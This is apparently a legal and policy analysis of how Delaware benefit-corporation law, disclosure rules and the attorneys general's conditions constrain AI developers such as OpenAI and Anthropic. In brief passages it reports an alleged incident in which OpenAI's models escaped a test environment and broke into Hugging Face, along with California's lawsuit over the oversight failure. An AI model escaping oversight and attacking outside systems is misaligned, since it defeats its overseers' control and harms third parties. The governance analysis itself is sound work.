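**Filing the complaint.** The stockholder would probably have to bring a derivative suit. Delaware requires such plaintiffs to ask the board to sue first, or to allege specific facts showing that at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially. Plaintiffs often show this by establishing that the directors face a serious risk of personal liability, but exculpation combined with section 365(c) removes most of that risk. These rules about damages could therefore help end even a suit that asks only for an injunction.

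Releasing a model is not a sale of control, so a judge applying the safe harbour would probably ask only whether the directors had been grossly negligent in informing themselves. Directors who read the memo, questioned the people who wrote it and discussed the danger to the public would easily meet that standard. The stockholder would need to show something much worse, such as that the board received the warning and voted without reading it.

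The waste test would be no easier for a stockholder to meet. Waste depends on what the company received, and the developer would receive revenue from the model. Danger to other people has little bearing on the test. In ordinary English, "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" could describe a profitable but reckless release, and a future plaintiff could argue for that broader meaning, since nobody argued the point in *Drakes Landing*. But Cook had a good reason to read the phrase narrowly, because Delaware judges had used almost the same words to define waste long before the PBC statute existed.

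**Damages.** Suppose the stockholder proved that the directors had ignored the memo, and a judge found them grossly negligent. If the charter had the usual exculpation clause, they would still pay no damages. The stockholder could argue that they had acted in bad faith, but section 365(c) would block that argument unless a director had a conflict of interest, such as owning a business that needed the model immediately. Directors who knew that the release broke a safety law would be at greater risk of having to pay, because exculpation does not cover knowing violations of the law.

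The stockholder's most useful remedy would be **an injunction**, which exculpation leaves open, as the National Law Review notes. Delaware judges sometimes stop a board's plans. In October 2026 the Court of Chancery blocked a change to the share structure of Cloudflare, an internet services company that is not a PBC. According to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*, the court found a reasonable chance that stockholders could prove a special committee had acted to appease the founders. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that the court later cleared the way for Cloudflare to seek immediate review. That dispute was about loyalty, which judges are used to assessing. They would be much more reluctant to decide whether a model was safe. They would more likely order the board to decide again with proper information, and the board could then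 read the memo and still release the model.

Timing is another problem. The MPower plaintiffs sued more than four months after the deal. They asked Cook for a fast hearing, but Cook refused about two weeks later, and they dropped their request for an injunction at the final argument. A stockholder who first spent weeks obtaining records would probably be too late to stop the release of a model. The company could still withdraw a model that ran on its own servers, but not one that other people had already downloaded.

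The stockholder might do better if the board never made a decision, because section 365's safe harbour protects "a decision". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch on social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Section 365 did not apply because a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI at the time, but if the same thing happened at a PBC, the safe harbour might not help the directors. The stockholder could bring an oversight claim, usually called a *Caremark* claim, alleging that directors had in bad faith failed to set up or monitor a system for reporting serious risks. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis noted in May 2026 that no Delaware court had yet ruled on such a claim about AI (*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*).

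A chief executive who hid the memo from the board could face a claim for damages even if the directors did not. Section 365(b) protects only directors, and an exculpation clause cannot protect officers from damages in a derivative suit.

### Does this deference defeat the mission or protect it?

In *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, written before the ruling, Santa Clara University law professor Yosifon argues that the PBC form gives directors exceptional power. Directors of an ordinary corporation can choose how to pursue profit, but PBC directors can also choose how much profit matters compared with other goals. Yosifon warns that this freedom may make them bolder instead of gentler. In one example, the board of an AI developer with an environmental mission accepts calamitous local damage from the energy needed for training because it expects AI to benefit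 the environment later.

*Drakes Landing* mostly supports this argument. The directors won at the first stage with no evidence that they had balanced anything. A board like the one in Yosifon's example would have a stronger defence if it had kept good minutes.

But Yosifon exaggerates the effect of section 365(c). The essay's quotation leaves out the words that limit the section to exculpation and indemnification and let a charter provide otherwise. The essay then suggests that PBC directors are not liable for bad-faith oversight failures related to balancing. That may be true of damages if the charter has an exculpation clause, but section 365(c) does not stop a judge from finding a breach and issuing an injunction. Yosifon also thinks PBC stockholders lack even the limited means of embarrassing a board that stockholders have in ordinary corporations. They can still inspect records under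 section 220, although the company can restrict how they use them. These corrections matter less in practice, because the hypothetical stockholder would struggle to get an injunction in time.

The ruling seems to help the mission much more when a board wants to resist investors. Suppose the directors of an AI developer have decided to sell it, and the highest bidder plans to disband the safety team. The board could accept a lower bid from a buyer who would keep the team. Morrison Foerster reports that some lawyers call this defence a "sweet pill", after the "poison pill" that companies use against hostile takeovers. This protection is valuable because investors are most likely to sue over a sale.

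Lawyers who welcome the decision still advise boards to be careful. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that often defends companies against takeovers, writes that PBC status is "not a free pass" and recommends keeping a clear record that directors considered the relevant interests. This is sensible advice, and it may lead boards to discuss safety when they otherwise wouldn't. It also shows how little the law demands, because a board that has already made up its mind can easily produce such a record.

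Investors have their own reason to dislike this deference. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, object that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from people seeking profit and then let "self-appointed individuals" decide how much of that profit to give up. The safe harbour would make it hard for those investors to challenge a sacrifice of profit they thought foolish, just as it makes it hard for the stockholder in the hypothetical to challenge a release.

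Section 365(b) protects informed and disinterested directors whichever interest they favour, so it matters a great deal who appoints them. If the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed directors who cared mainly about revenue, a stockholder could rarely use the balancing requirement to stop them.

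## What must a benefit corporation report, and would stricter reports help?

The MPower plaintiffs lost partly because they had no facts about how the directors had weighed the company's mission. Section 366 of Delaware's corporation law requires every PBC to report in writing on its mission, but the company chooses what to measure, and only stockholders have a right to see the report.

### What section 366 requires

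The Delaware Code requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it materially affects. The statement must set out the board's objectives and its standards for measuring progress. It must also give "objective factual information" based on those standards and assess how far the company has succeeded.

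The board picks the standards, so the word "objective" demands less than it seems to. Suppose the developer that released a model against its safety team's advice had chosen to measure its progress by the number of safety papers it published. It could truthfully report 40 papers, call the period a success and leave out the release, and the statement would still contain everything the section requires.

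Nobody outside the company has to check the statement, and the company does not have to file it with the state. A charter or bylaws may, but need not, require more frequent statements, publication, or the use of an outside standard or certification. Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021, so it should have given its investors at least two statements by the end of 2025, but the public had no statutory right to read them. OpenAI Group PBC took its present form in October 2025, so the statute alone would not require a statement from it until October 2027.

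### Who could sue over a missing or empty statement?

The ownership threshold in section 367 covers only suits over the balancing requirement. A company that sends no statement violates section 366 instead, so a stockholder with a single share could probably sue. The judge could easily decide the case and order the company to send the statement. This is only a reading of the text, since *Drakes Landing* did not concern reporting.

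An empty statement is harder to challenge. A stockholder could complain that it contained no factual information at all, but not that its objectives were weak, because the section does not say how ambitious they must be. The directors might also argue that choosing objectives is a balancing decision. If a judge agreed, the stockholder would have to meet the ownership threshold and overcome the safe harbour.

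Directors take the greatest legal risk if they lie. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Malone v. Brincat* (1998) that directors who knowingly give stockholders false information breach their fiduciary duties, even when they are not asking stockholders to vote. Section 365(c) limits directors' liability for failing to balance competing interests, but a deliberate lie is unlikely to count as such a failure.

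### Stricter rules in other states

The Model Act requires a benefit corporation to report every year on its overall social and environmental performance, measured against a standard that an independent organisation has written. The company must send the report to shareholders and post it on its website. If it applies the standard differently from one year to the next, it must explain why. The company does the measuring itself, and the act does not require an audit.

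A general standard of this kind would also miss most of what matters about an AI developer. Such standards typically cover pay, suppliers, energy use and the like, so a developer could score well on all of them even if it released a dangerous model that year.

Suing over a missing report is probably harder under the Model Act than in Delaware. The act allows claims for breach of its duties only in a benefit enforcement proceeding, so a shareholder must hold 2% of a class of shares to sue for a report that the company should have posted online.

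Minnesota relies on a public official instead. A benefit corporation there must file a report with the secretary of state every year, and it can lose its status if it doesn't. The official only has to check whether the report was filed and doesn't have to judge whether the company has served the public, but this means a worthless report passes if it is filed on time.

*An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by the law professor J. Haskell Murray, found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations examined had produced the report the law required. This is weak evidence about a company with a large legal department, because the count is more than a decade old and most benefit corporations then were small and new. Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to forget a filing. The more realistic risk is that they publish a polished report on time but leave out unfavourable information.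 Researchers cannot repeat Murray's count for Delaware without a public list of the state's PBCs.

### What Anthropic published in 2026

Anthropic has gone further than Delaware requires by making its *2026 Public Benefit Report* public and planning to publish one every year. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword that the report "lays out how we define success" and that nobody should take the company's progress on faith.

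The report divides the charter's one-sentence purpose into five "pillars", which Anthropic describes in these terms:

- The technical problems of AI safety are solved, so that developers can build powerful AI without severe, irreversible harms.
- Developers everywhere follow safe practices, with industry norms and regulation behind them.
- Democracies hold the lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace.
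- AI brings unprecedented growth, and the prosperity lets every person pursue a good life.
- The benefits reach people everywhere, and so do the opportunities.

These are conditions of the world rather than commitments by Anthropic to act. They are ambitious, and nobody could claim to have achieved them yet. But no single company can bring them about or prevent them, so progress or failure on a pillar is little evidence of how Anthropic's directors behaved. Amodei partly concedes this in the foreword, where she distinguishes outcomes the company controls from those it can reach only with partners.

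The third pillar, that democracies should hold the lead, is also a political position. Many people would defend it, but the charter refers to humanity, and much of humanity lives outside democracies and might not want them to lead. The goal also suits Anthropic as an American company with Chinese competitors. Section 366 still allows Anthropic to choose it.

An outsider could check some of the foreword's examples. The World Health Organization's Africa office could confirm that Claude has cut the time it needs to produce an Ebola situation report from as much as a day to under an hour. The International Rescue Committee could confirm that clinic dashboards in Burkina Faso flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Checking the claim that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws would take more work and depend on how many of the flaws were public. Confirming all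 of this would show that Claude is useful, but not how often Anthropic's safety staff had objected to a release or what happened when they did.

Much of what Anthropic counts as public benefit is also good business. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits in-house because they also have "for-profit value". That is probably true of most well-chosen research, and a discount for a charity is also a way of winning a customer. A list of such activities therefore cannot show whether the directors ever put the public first.

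In the same announcement, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval, with another 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% that the company's value rises above a baseline. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $75 billion. This commitment is easier to measure, because a yearly report could state how many shares the fund held, how much it had given away and to whom. Anthropic will own the fund outright, so outsiders will depend on the company for those figures unless someone audits them.

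The report ends with about two pages of commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees are better placed than any outside reader to assess the report because they are independent and have access to directors. But they are not auditors, and their commentary does not certify the report's figures. They also help choose the board, so if they judged its record harshly, they would partly be criticising their own choices.

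### OpenAI's annual mission report

OpenAI must report more than the statute requires, because it promised the attorneys general an annual public report on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, wrote in September that the first report would be due soon, as the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December 2026, although a document posted without an announcement would be easy to miss. This uncertainty is a small argument for central filing, since anyone could then check with a public office whether OpenAI had submitted its report.

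The coalition asked for reporting on eight topics. Several concern the Safety and Security Committee, a part of the nonprofit's board that can delay or stop a model's release. The topics also cover an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

| What the coalition asked OpenAI to report | What was public by September 2026 |
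|---|---|
| What counts as a "safety and security" decision, on which the PBC's directors may consider only the mission | OpenAI had not explained how it reads the phrase |
| When and how the committee has used its powers | Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified to two formal requests for delay |
| The committee's staff, money and access to technology | There was no sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC |
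| How the committee learned of safety incidents | OpenAI said the committee would oversee the Hugging Face investigation, but not what it knew beforehand |
| How directors on both boards handle divided loyalties | They must attend annual training |
| How OpenAI would keep its promise to stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project close to artificial general intelligence | The promise remains in the OpenAI Charter |
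| Whether the nonprofit's control would survive a stock market listing | The nonprofit's special shares currently give it that control |
| How the board decides which directors are independent | Two new directors run companies that are OpenAI customers |

These questions are better than the ones the pillars answer, because most have factual answers that someone else could prove wrong, such as whether the committee had its own staff in March. Not For Private Gain also asks for specific numbers on the committee's resources, so that readers can follow them from year to year. But the eight questions cover only who oversees whom, and OpenAI could answer them all fully without saying much about how dangerous its models are.

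Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's governance comes from one lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, and the public can't count on a lawsuit every year to supply such information. Kolter's account of the two delays, and of other occasions when the committee's requests for data held up a release, came out in testimony in that case. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's first year under the agreement, draws on documents from the same trial about deals with businesses in which OpenAI's executives or directors hold stakes, including a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras.

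### What a stricter rule would look like

The usual proposal is an annual public filing that reports on fixed indicators, with an independent audit and a penalty for failing to comply. Delaware could introduce the filing almost immediately by amending section 366 and giving its secretary of state a place to keep the documents. An audited report would be a burden for a small business, such as a bakery with a charitable purpose, so the legislature might limit the stricter rules to companies above a certain size.

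A statute could not list indicators of public benefit that suit both an eyewear company and an AI developer. It could require each company to name its own indicators in advance, report all of them every year, and keep reporting an old one for a few years after replacing it. A company could still choose poor indicators, but it could not drop one as soon as its results were bad.

AI developers already collect data suitable for these reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. It also gives Anthropic's current figures for these measures.

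Committing to a goal in advance also gives readers a standard by which to judge the company. The archive in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. In February 2026, Anthropic undertook to develop, by 1 January 2027, its own method of breaking its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its "bug bounty", which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards. An auditor might ask about the chemical weapons safeguards, which the goal also mentioned. Anthropic both set this goal and decided that it had met it, but outsiders can question that decision because the original wording is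 still available.

The most revealing indicator would be a record of conflicts between mission and revenue. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". Lévesque argues that the leading AI companies ultimately resolve such tensions in favour of financial interest. Neither Anthropic's pillars nor section 366 would let a reader check this. A company could list the year's decisions in which its directors thought the two conflicted, what they chose and roughly what it cost. It could delay publishing commercially sensitive cases for a year or two.

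An accountant can audit whether a company calculated a figure in the way it described, but checking whether a safeguard works requires people who can test the model. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement on 16 November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out protocols on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

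This is more outside scrutiny than any American benefit corporation law requires, but both companies volunteered for it and can presumably stop. If the law required an audit, a company could not refuse it or set the terms of its publication. Someone other than management should also choose the auditor, and at Anthropic the obvious candidate to do so is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. France already requires an independent check on companies that adopt a legal mission.

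**Penalty.** Minnesota's sanction, the loss of benefit status, could backfire badly with an AI developer because it also removes the duty to balance. A board that no longer wanted to pursue the mission might willingly miss the reporting deadline. A fine would avoid this problem, but it would have to be very large to deter a company worth more than $1 trillion. Delaware could instead deny directors the safe harbour in section 365(b) while their company was in default. An honest board would lose nothing, but directors responsible for a missing report would face greater legal risk.

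### Liability for misleading investors

A listed company already has a strong reason not to publish falsehoods. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) is a registration statement under the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 of that act lets buyers of the registered shares sue if the statement misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly.

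Investors who were misled by a later benefit report would usually turn to Rule 10b-5, made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule covers false statements in almost any document that investors might rely on. It also applies to sales of unlisted shares, so OpenAI's investors can use it. But it is harder to satisfy, because the investor must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement caused a loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also bring a case, and does not have to show a loss.

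Suppose Anthropic had told investors in the S-1 that it never released a model over its safety team's objection, and this was false. Section 11 measures an investor's loss from the price they paid, capped at the $83 offer price. Someone who bought at $107 on the first day could recover up to $3 a share if the price fell to $80, and nothing if it fell to $90. Rule 10b-5 has no such cap, but investors must prove the company's state of mind.

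The example depends on a specific promise, but most statements about a mission are vaguer. Judges treat claims such as "for the long-term benefit of humanity" as puffery, talk too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. A claim to have made significant progress is mostly an opinion, and a company is generally liable for a sincere opinion only if it conceals facts that undercut the basis for that opinion.

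A company takes even less legal risk by saying nothing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission cannot support a private claim for misleading statements under Rule 10b-5. The investor has to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. A company that publishes no figures on how often it overrules its safety staff has made no false statement about those figures. This kind of liability therefore encourages companies to be vague, which is a good reason for the law to require specific indicators instead of letting a company's lawyers choose what to report.

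Securities law also protects investors rather than the outsiders an AI developer might harm. If a reckless release injured thousands of outsiders but doubled the share price, investors would have no loss to claim for. A company that truthfully announced it had given safety no weight that year would not have misled anyone.

Public officials can sometimes protect the outsiders. California has sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state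 has yet to prove these allegations. The claim about misleading the public rests on California's general law against unfair competition, which also covers ordinary corporations.

The alleged assurances in the California case are relevant to reporting because they were specific. The state could compare "constant oversight" with what happened in July, but would have had far more trouble making such a comparison with a promise to benefit humanity.

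### Would better reports change how companies behave?

One reason for scepticism is that the company writes its own report. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic's structure gives it wide leeway over how to measure its benefit to society, and Kreps doubted whether people inside the Silicon Valley "bubble" would even ask the right questions. An annual report from such a company may be sincere and still read like an advertisement. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, is more hopeful. He expects Anthropic to disclose much more as a listed company because so many people will be asking questions. He is probably right that it would disclose more, but investors mostly ask about things that affect the share price, so they may not ask about cases in which safety and profit conflict.

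Fixed indicators would make selective reporting harder, but people disagree about what the indicators mean. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin listed nine items that cast doubt on the company's commitment, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Anthropic's first proposed measure would track this kind of number. Calvin sees the figure as a warning sign, but according to Mowshowitz, Amodei regards it as ordinary business.

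Calvin also objects that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy abandons commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. He also responds with a list of decisions that cost the company money, including its support for California's AI safety law and its strict filters on biology. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

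An auditor could establish whether the 26% was accurate, what the old policy had promised and how much the filters had cost, but not who won that argument. Establishing those facts would still be useful, because the two men would then be disagreeing about values instead. A report does not need to grade the company, and trying to do so would probably make it worse.

Companies can also game a measure once they know people are watching it. If readers admired a high number of delayed releases, a developer could announce dates it never expected to meet and then claim to be delaying for safety. A conflict record would be harder to fake, provided the auditor could compare it with the board's minutes.

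The hardest objection to stricter reports is that they may have little effect once published. If the developer that overruled its safety team disclosed the decision a year later in a full, audited report, the model would already have been on sale for months. A stockholder who sued would still face the safe harbour, which better information does not weaken.

Still, nobody can enforce a duty without facts, which are now expensive to get. An audited public report could give a stockholder, for free, the credible basis for suspicion that a section 220 demand requires. It would help more against a pattern, such as directors recording a dozen conflicts over three years and resolving every one in favour of revenue, than against a single rushed release. Even that record might not defeat the safe harbour, but it would be better evidence that the balancing was a pretence than anything a stockholder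 can get now.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation could act on such a record by removing directors, without going to court. They can already ask for the information privately, but publishing it would let everyone else see what they knew when they decided to leave the directors in place.

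## What did two attorneys general secure from OpenAI, and can they enforce it?

Delaware's PBC statute gives no public official the job of enforcing a company's mission. OpenAI is a partial exception, because a charity controls it and attorneys general supervise charities. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware used that power to obtain about 20 commitments from OpenAI, some of which are much stricter than the statute's balancing requirement.

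### Why the states had power over OpenAI

A charity has no stockholders to sue its directors, and the people it is meant to benefit are often too numerous or too loosely defined to bring a case. State law therefore lets the attorney general sue on their behalf. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, therefore represents "all of humanity" in dealing with it.

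California has a claim to oversee OpenAI because OpenAI operates there. The memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI cites a state law on supervising charitable assets, which covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. The memorandum also mentions the state's power over assets held by "public benefit corporations". In California that phrase normally means a type of nonprofit, so this wording does not give the state the same power over companies such as OpenAI Group PBC.

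In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said it was complying fully with the law. Petitioners had raised questions about how far Bonta's authority extended and whether California or Delaware law applied, but OpenAI chose not to argue those points in detail. It later agreed in the memorandum that the San Francisco Superior Court would settle disputes over the conditions. The limits of California's authority therefore matter less for those conditions than for matters the memorandum doesn't cover.

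### What the restructuring put at risk

Until 2025 the nonprofit managed OpenAI's business through a wholly owned company. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the business into a PBC that the nonprofit would not control. The nonprofit would have shares and a staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Jennings had opened a review that October, and the California Attorney General's Office investigated for about a year and a half, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The restructuring closed on 28 October, after both states agreed not to object. The nonprofit received shares worth about $130 billion, compared with the $30 billion reportedly under discussion that January, but gave up its right to all profits above a cap on investors'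 returns.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers, governance and AI experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, had campaigned against the plan since April 2025. The coalition's *An Open Letter* (2025) warned of two losses in particular, one of which was the duty to put the mission first. Under the old business's operating agreement, its duty to the mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", whereas a PBC's directors only have to balance the two.

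The other loss was public enforcement. The nonprofit's board managed the business, so an attorney general who supervised the board could also challenge how it ran the business. The coalition pointed out that only stockholders could sue over the mission in a PBC.

OpenAI's promise to keep the nonprofit in control did not satisfy the coalition. In a second letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that the nonprofit's power to choose directors does not change their legal duties. If the nonprofit dismissed a director for favouring profit, the replacement would also have to balance the mission against profit and might make the same choice. Michael Dorff, the law professor who doubts that benefit corporation statutes are good enforcement tools, signed the letter.

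That argument looks weaker after *Drakes Landing*, because a PBC director who wants to favour the mission can nearly always do so lawfully. A nonprofit that chose the PBC's directors well could therefore achieve a lot. But the coalition was right that nobody could make the nonprofit choose well unless the attorneys general kept some power over it. The coalition asked for a charter clause putting the mission first in everything, along with either much stronger powers for the nonprofit or an independent system of enforcement. OpenAI agreed to a narrower version.

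### The main conditions

Some of the conditions bind OpenAI through the PBC's charter and others through contracts. In the table, "agreements" means California's memorandum and Delaware's statement of no objection. Nobody has yet tested these remedies in court.

| Condition | What makes it binding | Who could enforce it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBC directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | The PBC's charter | A stockholder, including the nonprofit | An order to stop or reconsider a decision |
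| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC | The nonprofit | An order to obey the committee |
| The nonprofit appoints PBC directors and can remove them | The PBC's charter | The nonprofit | A ruling on who the directors are |
| Two directors sit only on the nonprofit's board | The agreements | The attorneys general | An order to appoint them |
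| The nonprofit gives notice before major changes of control or mission | The agreements | The attorneys general | An order delaying the change |
| OpenAI publishes an annual report and meets state officials | The agreements | The attorneys general | An order to publish or attend |

Charity law also applies to everything the nonprofit does. Its directors must use their powers to further the mission, so an attorney general could sue them for failing to enforce the conditions that only the nonprofit or another stockholder can enforce directly.

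On safety and security issues, PBC directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. If OpenAI's safety team wanted three more months to test a model, the directors could not lawfully overrule the team to protect revenue. They could still argue that falling behind a less careful competitor would be bad for humanity. The OpenAI Charter of 2018 gives that argument some support, because it states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. A board that wanted to release the model early for commercial reasons could therefore claim that it was serving the mission.

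A stockholder might find this rule easier to enforce than the balancing requirement. The ownership threshold in section 367 applies to suits over balancing, but this rule replaces balancing with a single goal, so a stockholder with one share might be able to sue. For the same reason, the safe harbour in section 365(b) might not protect the directors. OpenAI could reply that the rule only adjusts how its directors balance competing interests, and no court has considered the question.

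The attorneys general are in a more awkward position. In California's memorandum, OpenAI represents that the PBC's charter "contains a provision" imposing the rule. Directors who ignored the provision would violate the charter, but OpenAI could argue that it had kept its word to the state because the charter still contained the provision.

The rule's scope is also unclear. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), Aguilar and Bracy, who lead organisations in EyesOnOpenAI, another coalition critical of the company, note that the PBC's charter does not define safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), calls the rule the most important improvement on the original plan, but regrets that it does not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and mission conflict, such as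 lobbying.

The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. If the PBC released a model anyway, the nonprofit could ask a judge to enforce the contract between them. OpenAI agreed to give California that contract but has not published it. The September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority is not public either. OpenAI may change that authority but must notify the attorney general before any material change.

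The nonprofit can appoint the PBC's board through a special class of shares called Class N, which is separate from its financial stake. Aguilar and Bracy point out that the nonprofit could sell that whole stake and still control the board.

Other stockholders cannot appoint directors, but by a two-thirds vote they can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carried one vote and the nonprofit voted its original 26% against removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to be in favour. Investors are therefore unlikely to remove directors for now. Removal would become easier if the nonprofit sold its shares or new investors diluted its stake.

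The nonprofit could also give up control voluntarily, because the memorandum leaves it free to part with its Class N shares. The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. Bonta could then ask a judge to block the change as a breach of the nonprofit directors' duties, but the memorandum does not give him a veto.

**Notice and information.** The same 21-day notice rule covers changes to the PBC's mission, cuts to the Class N shares' rights and moving either headquarters out of California. The 21 days do not start if the notice omits material facts. The state can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit would not have to pay for experts used in everyday oversight, such as examining whether the committee was right to approve a model.

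The state relies on meetings for routine information. Members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet twice a year, and senior people from the PBC must be available every quarter. These private meetings could reveal problems long before the annual public report does, although OpenAI helps to set the agenda.

### How a state could take OpenAI to court

California's memorandum is a contract between the state and the nonprofit. The PBC is not named as a separate party, though many of the promises concern its conduct. If the PBC published no annual report, Bonta would therefore probably sue the nonprofit, and a judge could order the nonprofit to use its control over the PBC to get a report published.

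The memorandum sets no fine for a broken promise, and the state would struggle to prove damages because it would rarely have lost money. The realistic remedy is an order to comply. Such an order suits a promise to appoint a director or give notice, since anyone can see whether OpenAI has done it, but it suits the promise to have "robust" conflict of interest policies much less well. OpenAI cannot end any of these promises on its own, because ending the memorandum requires both parties' written consent.

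California's agreement not to object also depended on the information OpenAI had provided being accurate and complete. If OpenAI had concealed something important, Bonta could argue that the state was free to challenge the restructuring. A court seems very unlikely to undo it, though, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 alone from investors who were buying into the new structure. The threat of a challenge would be more useful for getting better terms.

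Charity law gives the attorneys general a broader claim. Suppose the Safety and Security Committee approved a dangerous model because a delay would reduce the value of the nonprofit's shares. An attorney general could accuse the committee's members of breaching their duties to the mission and ask a court to correct the breach or, in a serious case, remove them.

This would be easier in some ways than the stockholder suit against a PBC's board. An attorney general does not need to own shares, can demand documents by subpoena before suing, and would not face the safe harbour in section 365(b), which protects only PBC directors. But a judge would hesitate to overrule a committee that had read the warnings and honestly thought the risk acceptable. The state would need evidence of a bad motive or serious neglect, and would need it before the release to prevent any harm.

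According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general supervise less of OpenAI's business than they did before 2025, because the nonprofit now manages less of it. But they now have regular meetings and specific promises to check, where before they had a general power that they seldom needed to exercise. The paper says this may well lead to more supervision in practice, if their offices keep asking questions.

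### The first year

When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). This was somewhat unfair, because the nonprofit's board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, although he returned within days.

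Zico Kolter's testimony is better evidence against Weissman's claim. Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that it had formally requested delays twice, and added that nobody had pushed back. But the public does not know why the committee asked for the delays or how long they lasted. The lack of resistance could mean that the PBC respects the committee, or that the delays did the company little harm.

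OpenAI has also met the condition about nonprofit directors. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the Safety and Security Committee and attend the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

*OpenAI Report Card* calls this "the bare minimum" and criticises its timing as last-minute. That seems harsh, since the appointment came seven weeks before the deadline and gave the committee an expert in its subject. The critics' main objection, that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on the PBC's board, is stronger. Kolter and Christiano would need a majority of six to remove any of the PBC's directors, so at least four people who sit on that board would have to join them.

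The overlap between the two boards weakens most of the conditions that depend on the nonprofit. In principle, the nonprofit can sue the PBC for ignoring the committee, but nearly the same people would be on both sides. The directors' yearly training on their separate duties may help those who are conscientious, but it would not stop others from neglecting those duties.

Some directors' financial interests further complicate these duties. Not For Private Gain reported that six of the ten directors serving in early September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The agreements require a majority of the PBC's board to be independent, but they let that board decide whether a director's outside interests affect independence.

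The nonprofit also gains when the PBC grows quickly. It holds a warrant that entitles it to extra shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards releasing models sooner. The nonprofit can spend its wealth on good causes, so its directors might sincerely believe that faster growth serves humanity.

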